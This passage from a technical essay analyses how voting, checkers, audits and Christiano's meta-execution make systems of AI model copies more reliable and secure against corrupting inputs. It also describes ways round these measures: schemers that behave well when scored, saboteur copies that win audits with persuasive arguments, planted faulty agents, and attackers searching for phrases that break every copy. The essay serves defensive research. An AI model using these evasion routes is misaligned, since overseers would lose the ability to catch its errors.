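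Their formula for the error rate that remains with unlimited voters is Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ), where ε is one copy's error rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives the same minimum for the best possible way of combining the answers, so a better voting rule wouldn't lower it. With ρ = 0.6, a 20% error rate falls only to 14%, but a 1% error rate falls to 0.13%. The second figure depends on the formula's assumption that errors overlap less as they become rarer, and an input that corrupts every copy breaks that assumption.

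Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, show why extra samples from one model add so little. The samples are independent given the question, but they are correlated overall because the model is reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others. As voters are added, the vote converges on whatever answer the model gives most often. Across 13 open models, the correlation averaged 0.78. On school arithmetic problems, one copy had a 34.3% chance of being right and 30 copies had a 54.4% chance of including at least one right answer, but going from 2 voters to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

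Most of these models had to answer before giving any reasoning. The two that reasoned first had a lower correlation (0.66 against 0.81) and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from a 30-way vote. Letting copies reason separately therefore seems to make some of their errors random, which a vote can remove. Raising the randomness of the sampling didn't work in the one model where Fortuna and Bertalanič tested it on these tasks, because the extra samples were mostly wrong.

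### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that a good share of failures are random in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They split a model's error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. If a model always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. They sampled at least 30 answers to each question and found that the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety.

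They also drew 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. Redundancy can therefore remove almost all of the variance but none of the bias. The copies also have to vote before any irreversible action, because an agent acting in the world usually can't go back and try again.

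Critics have disputed what the variance share means. RobertM, a forum writer, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper shifts from its technical sense of "incoherence" to the ordinary one. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a more specific fault. When a model's most common answer to a question is right, the metric counts nearly all its error on that question as variance, however rarely the model is wrong. Four alternative measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family tested, including two families where the original metric rose. This undermines the suggestion that larger models are sometimes less coherent. The fault matters less to a builder deciding whether to use voting, because a large vote gets a question right when the model's most common answer is right.

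An amplified system gives each copy a short piece of work, and the results on reasoning length suggest that short pieces produce less variance relative to bias. There should be fewer errors in total, but voting may remove a smaller share of them.

### What diversity buys

Adding a new model family to a panel makes its errors more independent than adding a new prompt does. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel of 21 judges, made by combining models and prompts, that sorted product data. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent voters. The panel still outperformed every individual judge.

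Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gave eight copies of a model different strategies for 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. An equal mix of four strategies solved 38 problems, against an average of 39.3 for eight identical prompts, a difference within the noise. Nitarach argues that the copies' errors were already uncorrelated, but the evidence for that is an artefact. The formula used to measure correlation on each problem always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, whatever the model does, and it leaves out problems that all attempts solved or all attempts failed. Why the different prompts didn't help remains unclear.

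Adding models can lower accuracy if some are weaker. Fortuna and Bertalanič chose the best five-model panel they could find on half of their questions and tested it on the rest. The panel scored 83.2%, while its strongest member scored 86.8% alone. On numerical estimates, however, five small models from different developers did better together than the best of the five did alone, because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

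Turkmen and colleagues proved that picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. When errors overlap, they recommend adding models one at a time according to how much new information each brings. This did better on two sets of exam questions and one of film reviews. To keep one family of models from dominating the vote, *Hidden Clones* (2026) recommends letting each family vote internally and then giving each family one vote. That helps when the families differ in size and none is usually wrong.

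Giving the copies different information can help when using different models doesn't. Aksu proved that no series of checks based on the same evidence can do better than the best single decision from that evidence. If three copies read the same misprinted rainfall table in the engineer's document, they will all undersize the drain, whichever companies trained them. A copy that gets its rainfall figures from another source might catch the mistake.

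### How to run the test

The most useful number for an assessor is the repeat rate s, the chance that a second copy fails on an input where one copy has already failed. If copies fail at rate ε, then s = ε + γ(1 − ε), so s is close to the correlation γ when failures are rare.

The repeat rate also limits how much a three-way vote can help. If the vote fails whenever at least two copies fail, it fails at a rate between εs and 3εs, because any given pair fails together with probability εs and there are three pairs. In the system where ten calls must all go right, the calls multiply that rate by about ten. Voting can therefore stop failures from growing only if s is below about one in ten, and is sure to do so only if s is below about one in thirty. The correlations in these studies, from 0.34 between model families to 0.78 within one model, are far above both figures. If an amplified system's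 serious failures overlapped as much as ordinary mistakes do, three-way voting would not keep the loop stable.

It is unknown whether they overlap that much. These studies measured errors of competence, mostly on questions with an answer key, and models with similar training data often lack the same knowledge. Corrigibility failures could overlap less if they are random lapses, like Christiano's one bad day in a million. They could also overlap completely if they come from an unintended goal learned in training, since copies of one model would share that goal. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the *Hot Mess* paper, wrote that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the test gives the schemer a reason to act. If it behaves well whenever someone is scoring it, rerunning the test will show no failures.

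A little evidence suggests that safety behaviour varies at random. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites work in which models often switched between refusing and obeying the same harmful request when only the random seed or the sampling temperature changed. If a model obeys such a request 20% of the time, the majority of three independent samples will obey it 10.4% of the time.

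An assessor can estimate the repeat rate cheaply by rerunning only the failures:

1. Collect inputs from real runs of the system, including the subquestions that copies write for one another. Run the model once on each and score the result for misbehaviour as well as for mistakes.
2. Run each failed input ten more times with fresh copies. The share of these reruns that fail is an estimate of s. Leave out the original failure, which would bias the estimate upwards.
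3. Rebuild the failed inputs with the same content in a different form, and run those.
4. Run the failed inputs on models from other developers.

Suppose a model fails on ten of 1,000 inputs, and the assessor reruns each failed input ten times. About one of the 100 reruns should fail if the failures were random, and nearly all should fail if the inputs caused them. When an input fails all ten reruns, the assessor can be 95% confident that the model fails on it at least 74% of the time, so a vote among copies would make failure on that input more likely.

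Checking whether copies agree can't replace scoring their answers. *PromptNCE* (2026) ran a model ten times to estimate how strongly pairs of words are associated. The ten rankings correlated with each other at 0.86 but with the true ranking at only 0.43. Averaging all ten raised the correlation with the true ranking to 0.44.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, gives an example of the third step. It used two sets of documents for each question and divided a model's failure rate on the second set after failing on the first by its failure rate after succeeding on the first. This ratio would be 1 if errors were purely random. It ranged from 3.0 for a Mistral model to 10.7 for a Gemini model, with GPT-5.5 at 6.8, so most of the errors were stable false beliefs.

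The builder can use the results to choose a remedy for each failed input. If a copy fails on well under half of the reruns, voting among copies of the same model should help. If one model nearly always fails and others succeed, the builder needs a panel of different models, or consensus sampling across them. If every model fails every time, adding voters won't help, and the builder should try the schemes that limit how much of the input each copy sees. Those schemes can help when something in the input causes the failure, which the assessor can check by removing parts of the input and running it again. If the failure stops when one paragraph is removed, that paragraph is the likely cause. If the failure persists whatever the assessor removes, the models probably lack some knowledge or skill that the task requires, and limiting what each copy sees won't help.

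## Checking every step of a long task

Builders can have several copies of a model each do the whole job and vote on the finished results, or have the copies vote on every step. Voting only at the end fails on long jobs. If a copy gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing 1,048,575 steps without a mistake is about one in 10^4,577, so there will be no correct result to vote for. Voting on every step can raise the chance of a flawless run to 99%, using about four model calls per step.

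### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out whole solutions usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

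Meyerson and colleagues asked fresh copies of a model for each move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and each copy replied with the next move and the position after it. A program collected replies until one had k more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next step.

To see how reliable this is, suppose each copy is right with probability p and, pessimistically, that all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image in which right and wrong votes trade places. The original has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The odds of a correct decision are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, which means that the step goes right with probability

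1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, a step goes wrong about once in 970,000 decisions, and the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is about 34%. With k = 4, a step goes wrong about once in 96 million decisions and the chance rises to about 99%. The lead that a builder needs depends mainly on how often a single copy errs:

| Error rate of one copy | Smallest lead for a 95% chance of no error | Average votes per step | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps |
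|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 97.6% |
| 40% | 42 | 210 | 95.9% |

The length of the task matters much less. With p = 0.99, raising the required lead by one vote allows about 99 times as many steps at the same reliability.

Taking a simple majority of three votes would be far less accurate and save almost no votes. With a 1% error rate per vote, it gets about three steps in 10,000 wrong, or more than 300 over the whole puzzle, compared with about one when a lead of three is required. Requiring that lead takes 3.06 votes per step on average. It is more accurate because any disagreement leads to more votes, whereas a simple majority accepts a two-to-one split.

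The steps have to be small, because copies can outvote a mistake only if their correct answers match. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call. With a 1% error rate and the same lead, the job costs about 2.7 times as much if each copy does 100 steps, and about 23,000 times as much if each does 1,000, since hardly any copy gets all 1,000 right.

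They chose the model by estimating each candidate's error rate on a sample of steps and projecting the cost of a run with a 95% chance of success. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost by thousands of dollars, although o3-mini made fewer mistakes and gpt-4.1-nano cost less per token (a word or a piece of one). The open model gpt-oss-20B had an even lower projected cost, but its provider's service was less reliable. The calculation gave k = 3, so the run needed at least 3.1 million replies.

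Meyerson and colleagues also used "red-flagging", which meant discarding any reply that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, and drawing another. Replies of up to about 700 tokens were wrong about 0.1% of the time, and longer ones about 10%. Long replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the mistakes that copies shared. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the entire run. This happened much more often when the program accepted long replies and tried to repair malformed ones, and strict discarding made it less frequent.

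The system solved the puzzle without error. Most steps finished in three rounds of voting, but one took 18, and Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few steps were much harder.

The experiment was a single run on a puzzle that suits the method unusually well. The experimenters supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the copies only had to follow instructions. Given the strategy, each step had one right reply, so a program could count exact matches. In Christiano's example of 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely, voting would take many more calls and the bad answer would still win 1% of the time.

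The right answer also has to be the most likely one at every step, which high average accuracy doesn't guarantee. If copies get one step right only 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes settles that step correctly 77% of the time. The whole run then succeeds at most 77% of the time, however reliable the other million steps are. If copies get the step right only 40% of the time, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

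Most real tasks don't come already divided into steps. Meyerson and colleagues also built a more general version in which copies propose ways to split a problem and other copies vote on the proposals. They call its early results on multiplying large numbers promising. A bad split would spoil all the work below it, so the votes on splits matter more than the rest.

The method holds up fairly well against a copy that misbehaves on purpose. The formula assumes that all the wrong copies back the same answer, so it covers adversarial copies that push the same bad move, as long as they turn bad independently. The copies don't communicate, so an adversarial copy has only one vote and can't persuade the others. Red-flagging adds little, since a competent adversarial copy would presumably write short, well-formatted replies.

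Combining votes in a tree can also lose information. In Krishnamaneni's example of nine independent voters, the error rate rises from 1.96% to 3.02% if three groups of three report only their majority verdicts, because a unanimous group then counts the same as a split one. If the groups report their vote counts instead, the error rate stays at 1.96%.

### What a checker adds

Many steps can be worded correctly in more than one way, so counting identical replies won't work. A checker can still judge whether a reply is acceptable. By Aksu's odds rule, the checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α, where β is the share of right answers it accepts and α is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In lead-by-k voting, each extra vote of lead similarly multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single vote is right.

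Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 550 are right. A checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones passes 440 right answers and 90 wrong ones, which raises the odds that an answer is right from 1.22 to 1 to 4.89 to 1, a factor of four. A second checker with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, leaves 352 right answers and 18 wrong ones, multiplying the odds by four again. After five such checkers, about 180 right answers and an average of 0.14 wrong ones remain, so an answer that passes all five is right 99.9% of the time.

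The checkers also reject 370 of the 550 right answers, so the model has to write five or six answers for every one that gets through. Even so, checking needs only a few dozen calls, while voting would need nearer 950 votes to do as well. Aksu's higher figure of about 1,400 votes comes from a cautious bound.

The gain is largest in nested systems, where errors would otherwise compound. Aksu describes a tree four levels deep in which each node splits its problem into three. If the lowest copies are right 55% of the time and each combining step 90%, answers are right 15% of the time one level up and 0.3% two levels up. Seven independent checks of the same quality at each of the 121 nodes would make the whole tree right at least 99% of the time.

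In the system where ten calls must all go right, a checker that accepts 90% of good work and 10% of bad work divides a small failure rate by nine. That doesn't quite offset the tenfold growth caused by needing ten calls. Two such checkers, if they are independent, divide the rate by 81, so it shrinks every round.

Checking every step depends on the checker's accuracy, which can be very poor when models review one another's work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models each review 1,090 wrong programs that the models had written themselves, each paired with a correct program by the same model for the same request. Seven reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs. Three GPT models, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. For every reviewer, β exceeded α by at most 0.15.

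These figures imply that acceptance by even the best reviewer multiplied the odds that a program was correct by less than 1.6. Five checks of that strength, if they were independent, would match the single good checker that divides failures by nine. But if each reviewer rejects 58% of correct programs, five in a row would pass only 1.3% of them. Tests that run the program, or a proof checker where the task allows a formal proof, would help far more than another reviewer's opinion.

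The odds rule assumes that the system discards a rejected answer and draws a fresh one, but many systems ask for a revision instead. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) cites a study of four model families in which revisions made after a reviewer flagged an error were wrong 53–94% of the time. In its own tests, models that reviewed their own work caught more errors than any other reviewers, but they also rejected 35% of their correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. More capable reviewers helped, while reviewers below a certain level of capability added expense without changing the results.

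Repeated self-review does not reliably fix a bad plan. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which none of 217 planning runs returned to a clean plan. However, the setup put the planted fault back after each revision, which caused some of that persistence.

### Auditing the reasoning instead of counting answers

A majority vote counts answers without weighing the reasons behind them, so a correct minority always loses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe a program that splits each copy's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree, which forks wherever copies disagree. An auditor model reads the shared reasoning before a fork and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. They trained the auditor on forks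 where one branch led to the right answer and another did not, so that it would not just follow the majority.

Across four multi-agent systems and four sets of questions, the audit beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points, mostly by choosing correct answers that only a minority of copies had given. When the majority was wrong but some copy was right, the auditor found the right answer 65% of the time on school arithmetic and 82% of the time on competition problems. It also overturned about 3% of correct majorities on the arithmetic and 8% on the competition problems.

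By these numbers, an audit on the arithmetic questions produces a net gain if there is at least one rescuable mistake for every 24 correct majorities. On the competition problems, the break-even point is about one in ten. Rescuable mistakes become rarer as models improve, and the gain on the arithmetic questions shrank to 0.4–0.7 points with the strongest model. If every copy makes the same mistake, the tree has no fork and the auditor has nothing to compare.

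Auditing also uses fewer tokens than having a model judge every solution in full, about 970 per question compared with 1,760, because the auditor reads only the disputed parts. This makes it practical to audit at many steps of a task.

Yang and colleagues tested it on the copies' natural mistakes. Letting an auditor overturn a majority has a drawback when a copy is dishonest, because a lone saboteur that would lose a simple vote can win the audit by writing the more convincing argument. One remedy is to limit the auditor to raising objections and have fresh copies redo any step it disputes.

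### How an unchecked mistake spreads

In many systems, one copy's output is the next copy's only source. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes pipelines in which a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer work in sequence, each seeing only the previous agent's text and not the original documents. The reviewer can check whether the report is consistent, but not whether the researcher misread a figure. The paper proposes placing checks where they stop a mistake from reaching the next agent.

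Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, without the other agents knowing. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where work passes down a chain, by 10.5% in flat ones, where agents talk as equals, and by only 5.5% in hierarchical ones.

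Hierarchy is probably only part of the reason the hierarchical systems were more resilient. Huang and colleagues tested only two systems of each type, and they attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several agents' attempts at the same subtask. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only one writing the code. Redundancy at the faulty step therefore explains much of the difference.

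Performance dropped most on code, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation. The agents caught syntax errors more easily than code that ran but did the wrong thing. In one case, agents noticed a bug but accepted the code after someone added a comment saying the bug had been fixed.

Checking every message repaired most of the damage from a faulty agent. In one linear system of agents, the faulty agent cut the score on programming problems from 76.2 to 43.3. Adding an inspector that read and corrected every message raised the score to 74.4, and also telling the other agents to challenge one another raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. But the planted errors came from GPT-3.5, which was told to make mistakes, and a capable adversary would write errors that are harder to spot.

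The best evidence on natural mistakes comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. They estimated from the agents' records that errors grew 17.2-fold when independent agents' outputs were simply joined together, 7.8-fold when agents debated as equals and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work.

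The large growth factors measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The number of failed tasks rose only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Independent agents completed 37.0% of tasks, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. Teams with a coordinator completed 46.3%, so checking roughly undid the harm of splitting the work, but it took nearly four times as many turns. The independent agents didn't vote, so the 17.2 figure isn't evidence about redundancy with a majority rule. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the growth factor no longer predicted performance.

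The effect of splitting also depended on the task. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel. Every kind of team did 39–70% worse on Minecraft crafting puzzles, where each move depends on the last. Some teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do the job in three moves. The Towers of Hanoi is just as sequential, but each copy received the complete current position, and Meyerson and colleagues didn't have to fit all the copies into one agent's budget.

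A central coordinator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models mistakes like an infection. They grow at first if the chance that a mistake passes along a link, multiplied by the network's spectral radius (a measure of how well connected it is), exceeds the rate at which agents correct mistakes. The spectral radius is 9 for ten agents who all talk to one another and 3 for one hub exchanging messages with nine others. Yet in the experiments, mistakes quickly saturated networks with a hub and built up more slowly when agents talked directly. A hub can filter out mistakes efficiently if it checks what it receives, but otherwise it spreads them efficiently to the other agents.

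Faults in the supervising roles are therefore the most dangerous. Huang and colleagues found that planting errors in the agent that assigns tasks did more harm than planting them in the agent that carries out the tasks. *HARP* (2026) compromised one specialist agent in a larger system and found that routing and reusing its output turned limited local harm into much larger harm overall. Agents that assess risk, compliance or trust gave an attacker the most leverage, because the rest of the system treats their verdicts as evidence.

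A builder should use the most redundancy on outputs that many later steps rely on, including the checkers' own verdicts. To measure how much a check at one of those points helps, the builder can take correct intermediate results from real runs, plant errors in half of them, and count how many of each kind the checker accepts. Those two counts give β and α. A capable model should write some of the errors to get past the checker, because a checker that catches every careless mistake may still accept a deliberate one.

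## Splitting the input so that no copy sees much of it

Voting can't protect against a paragraph that corrupts every copy that reads it, and neither can a checker that has to read the same paragraph. Christiano proposed meta-execution for this case. Copies pass around pointers to the input, each copy reads only a small piece of it, and together they work out what the whole input means and what to do about it.

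A builder can't just find and block dangerous paragraphs, because the attacker may be smarter than the copies. Christiano therefore wanted a method that removes weaknesses without anyone discovering them. He also wanted each round to multiply the work of finding an attack. If an attack on one copy takes an hour to find, doubling that time in each of twenty rounds raises it to about 120 years, while adding an hour in each round raises it to only 21 hours.

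### Messages, pointers and budgets

The basic object in meta-execution is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to copies. A pointer is a label, such as [red], that stands for something without showing it. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* compares pointers to the arrows for turning to the next page of an electronic book. (Ought was a research organisation that tested schemes like this one with people.) The messages that a message points to can contain pointers too, so a tree of messages can hold a whole book or the record of a long calculation.

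A copy sees only a few messages at a time, starting with the one at the root of the tree. It can do four things:

1. Look: follow a pointer and read the message behind it.
2. Spawn: start a new copy and get a pointer to it.
3. Ask: send a message to a copy and read its reply. The message can include pointers, so a copy can write "sort the list [purple]" without having read the list.
4. Reply: finish its own work by sending an answer to its parent, the copy that started it.

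The first copy always gets the same question, "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The user's request is behind [blue], so even the copy in charge doesn't read it unless it decides to look. Christiano called this a level of indirection. In *What does meta-execution without indirection look like?*, Donovan asked what it was for and guessed that splitting up the work makes the system more capable, while the indirection makes it more secure. Nobody answered the question, but Donovan's guess fits the design.

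Each copy also has a budget. The first copy might get a billion operations, and every look or message uses one. A copy that asks a question has to give the recipient part of its own budget, and the recipient can return whatever it doesn't use. For example, a copy with 1,000 operations could ask ten others to read a page each and give each of them 90. Sending the messages uses ten operations, so the copy has 90 left for combining the replies. A copy that runs out must reply at once, though it may reply that it needs more.

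At the end, an ordinary program has to turn a tree of messages into an action without trusting any copy to write out the whole action. It asks for the first character of the output, then for the rest of the string, and repeats this until no characters are left. To get each character's numerical code, it asks whether the number is zero and whether it is even. It then asks the same questions about half the number, rounded down, and continues until it reaches zero, when it has enough answers to reconstruct the code. The letter N has code 78, which takes 15 questions, so a reply of 100 characters takes roughly 1,500. If a copy answers anything other than yes or no, the program asks again.

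### Why nothing gets overwritten

Messages and copies never change in this scheme. A copy that sorts [purple] returns a new list, [black], and [purple] stays as it was. When a copy answers a question, the system keeps the copy from before the question and adds a new version that remembers the exchange. If the question turns out to contain something suspicious, the asker can go back to the earlier version.

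Programmers call this style functional. Christiano chose it because copies would otherwise need to know when they may change something that others are using. Every program that overwrites its data has its own conventions about this, and the starting agent would have to know them in advance. If copies never overwrite data, each one only has to give an accurate and helpful answer. Ought similarly described the intended behaviour of a copy as returning whatever most helps its parent. That instruction would be much less clear if a copy's changes could affect distant parts of the tree without passing through its parent.

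The design also limits what a corrupted copy can do. It can mislead the copies it starts, and its parent through its reply, but it can't alter a message that an unrelated copy will read later.

### A corrupting sentence, piece by piece

Suppose every copy fails when it reads "not playing solitaire", an example from Christiano. An attacker adds the sentence "The inspector was not playing solitaire" to page 47 of the engineer's document. The engineer asks whether the document gives any reason to doubt the inspections. In the original ten-copy system, the copy that reads page 47 fails immediately.

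With meta-execution, the page arrives as a pointer to a list of sentences, and each sentence as a pointer to a list of words. For each word there is a copy that has read that word and can answer questions about it. Christiano sketched how copies might parse such a sentence, and with the details filled in it could go like this:

| Copy | What it sees | What it sends back |
|---|---|---|
| Copy for the second word | "inspector" | a person who checks work |
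| Copy for the fourth word | "not" | a word that reverses the claim |
| Copy for the fifth word | "playing" | taking part in whatever the next word names |
| Copy for the sixth word | "solitaire" | a pastime |
| Copy for the sentence | a pointer to the list of words, and the replies above | the claim that [p] did not do [q] |
| Copy that judges the claim | the claim that [p], a person who checks work, did not do [q], a pastime | no reason to doubt the inspections |

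The system has understood the sentence well enough to answer the engineer, and no copy has seen the three words together.

Splitting a thousand-word message this finely takes less computation than it seems to, because the builder can spread the work over several rounds. In the first round, copies that can each safely read one word work as a group that can safely read a sentence. Distillation turns that group into a single model. In the next round, copies of the new model each read a sentence, and together they read the message.

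The attacker still has some influence. Each copy that reads a single word reads one the attacker chose, so a single word that corrupts a copy would get through. The attacker can also write an enormous sentence that uses up the budget, so that the copies have to report that they couldn't finish the page. A builder should treat such a report as a warning, because otherwise an attacker could use it to hide page 47. Splitting doesn't help against lies either. If the attacker writes that the valve passed every test, the copies will parse the sentence correctly and may believe it.

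An attacker can also exploit the copies' own wording. The sentence "The inspector had given up one-player card games" contains none of the dangerous words, but a copy summarising it for its parent might well write that the inspector was not playing solitaire, and the parent would then fail.

### What a piece has to leave out

Splitting the input only helps if the pieces are safer than the whole. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano tried to work out when they would be. Imagine a well-meaning person who picks questions at random, and let µ(Q) be the probability of picking question Q. The complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), so questions that hardly anyone would ask are the most complex. Half the time, this person picks some question and then takes one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. If the subquestion Q′ comes up in answering Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

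µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) ÷ 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than the question it came from, as long as that question contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum. In practice, the subquestion must leave out enough that someone who sees it can't guess which question it came from with a probability better than 1 in 2N. If each question has 16 subquestions, that limit is 1 in 32, so the subquestion must leave out about five bits of information.

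A builder could roughly check how much of the original a subquestion reveals by showing people the subquestion and 32 documents and asking which document it came from. If they do much better than chance, it reveals too much. A question such as "what kind of thing does the word [x] name?" easily passes because it could come from almost any sentence, but a subquestion that quotes half of a strange paragraph fails because it could only have come from that paragraph.

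Christiano was sure this definition of complexity wasn't the right one and expected someone to find a better one. The argument also doesn't cover questions too simple to split. The copies have to handle all of those safely from the start, and someone has to test directly whether they do.

### The magic phrase

Christiano planned either to become convinced that meta-execution improves security or to find an obstruction, a type of weakness that doesn't become much harder to exploit after a round of amplification. The first of the three candidates he considered was a magic phrase, such as "not playing solitaire", that makes a copy fail.

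He made the case harder by supposing that a copy fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. A copy that received the text one letter at a time might get as far as "not playing so", imagine a few ways the phrase could end, and fail before the attacker's text was complete. The copy that judges the claim about the inspector has the same problem, because it knows that someone did not take part in a pastime and may wonder which pastime it was.

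In meta-execution, what a copy reads depends on both the attacker's input and the choices of the copies that processed it earlier. Those copies don't know the phrase, so they can't avoid it on purpose, but they can vary their wording at random. The attacker's document therefore has to make the copies produce the phrase themselves despite this variation, not just contain it.

Suppose a copy that reports on the inspector has ten equally likely ways to express each of the three parts of the phrase. It then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the exact phrase from one planted sentence, but an attacker who can plant 1,000 such sentences will succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

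Redundancy helps here because random wording makes an attack's success a matter of chance. If three fresh copies read the same passage, choose their words separately, and vote on a yes-or-no answer, two of them will fail together about three times in a million. The attacker's 1,000 sentences together then have only a 0.3% chance of success. Christiano was counting on this, so he needed meta-execution to block only the attacks that succeed with substantial probability, and he hoped that reliability amplification would remove the rest.

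The calculation assumes that copies are hard to predict, and a builder shouldn't rely on that. If a copy chooses the most obvious wording for each part 60% of the time, it will write the phrase about 22% of the time, and a three-way vote lowers that only to 12%. An attacker who has the same model can also run the system on many candidate sentences and keep the ones that work best. Each trial takes more compute than an attack on a single copy because the system makes more calls, but the defender also has to make those calls every time the system runs. The attack becomes harder to find only if the attacker also needs more trials, and Christiano had no estimate of how many more.

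He also accepted that the approach probably can't protect a system if the dangerous phrase is as common as "one more", because the copies will produce it constantly. Security amplification, like reliability amplification, needs a starting agent that is already fairly good.

### The unreasonably compelling argument

Christiano's second candidate was an argument that wrongly convinces a copy. Suppose the copies judge people's arguments well, and the builder wants them to judge arguments made by something much cleverer. Changing how the copies handle individual words doesn't help, because they eventually have to evaluate the argument.

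The copies might be able to evaluate a persuasive argument in the abstract, without reading the passage that makes it. Suppose the engineer's document argues at length that the overflow valve is unnecessary because it has never opened and equipment that is never used is unnecessary. One copy could be asked whether "[v] is [u]" follows from "[v] is [n]" and "everything that is [n] is [u]". It can tell that it does without knowing what any of the pointers stand for. A different copy could be asked whether everything that is never used is unnecessary, and it may think of fire extinguishers and say no.

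Christiano considered an evaluation bad if a person who fully understood how it worked wouldn't think they should have been persuaded. He saw two ways an argument could still be misleading if it seemed convincing after this kind of review. A step might be wrong, in which case the copies can split it further, or the reviewer might be wrong to think that such a series of steps should convince anyone.

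Ought (2020) tested how well people can judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and quotations, and another expert chose quotations that counted against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

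When the judges saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. On cases two levels deep, the best settings accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. But Ought picked those settings after seeing the results, and a different way of combining the judges' estimates accepted nine of the false claims. Judges who looked at the same step also disagreed a lot, so the accuracy depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates.

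In eight of those nine cases, the judges missed that part of the claim had no evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film banned in China had carried its political statement around the world. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, which together seemed to support the claim. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing.

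This is a problem for abstract review, because a copy that sees one step through pointers has even less context than Ought's judges had. But the copy can ask questions, which the judges couldn't. A builder could require the copy at each step to ask which parts of the conclusion don't appear in any premise. The experiment was small and used human judges, so a builder would have to repeat it with the model in question.

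### Arguments that survive every review

Christiano worried most about a fixed point, an argument that convinces a copy, still convinces it when it reviews an abstract account of its own reasoning, convinces it again when it reviews that review, and so on forever. If an attacker could construct one, no number of rounds would make an attack harder to find than that argument.

He wasn't sure how much to worry about it. He found it very hard to think of a plausible example of a plainly wrong argument with this property. He also thought that an argument that passes every review is probably convincing for reasons the copy endorses, so it may not be fair to call it unreasonable.

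But wrong arguments of this kind don't seem so hard to find. If every copy believes that equipment which has never been used is unnecessary, the argument against the valve will pass at every level, because every reviewer will endorse the false premise. Copies of one model often share false beliefs, as they did in the tests for correlated errors, and adding levels of review doesn't correct a belief that every copy holds. An attacker who knows of such a belief only has to build an argument on it.

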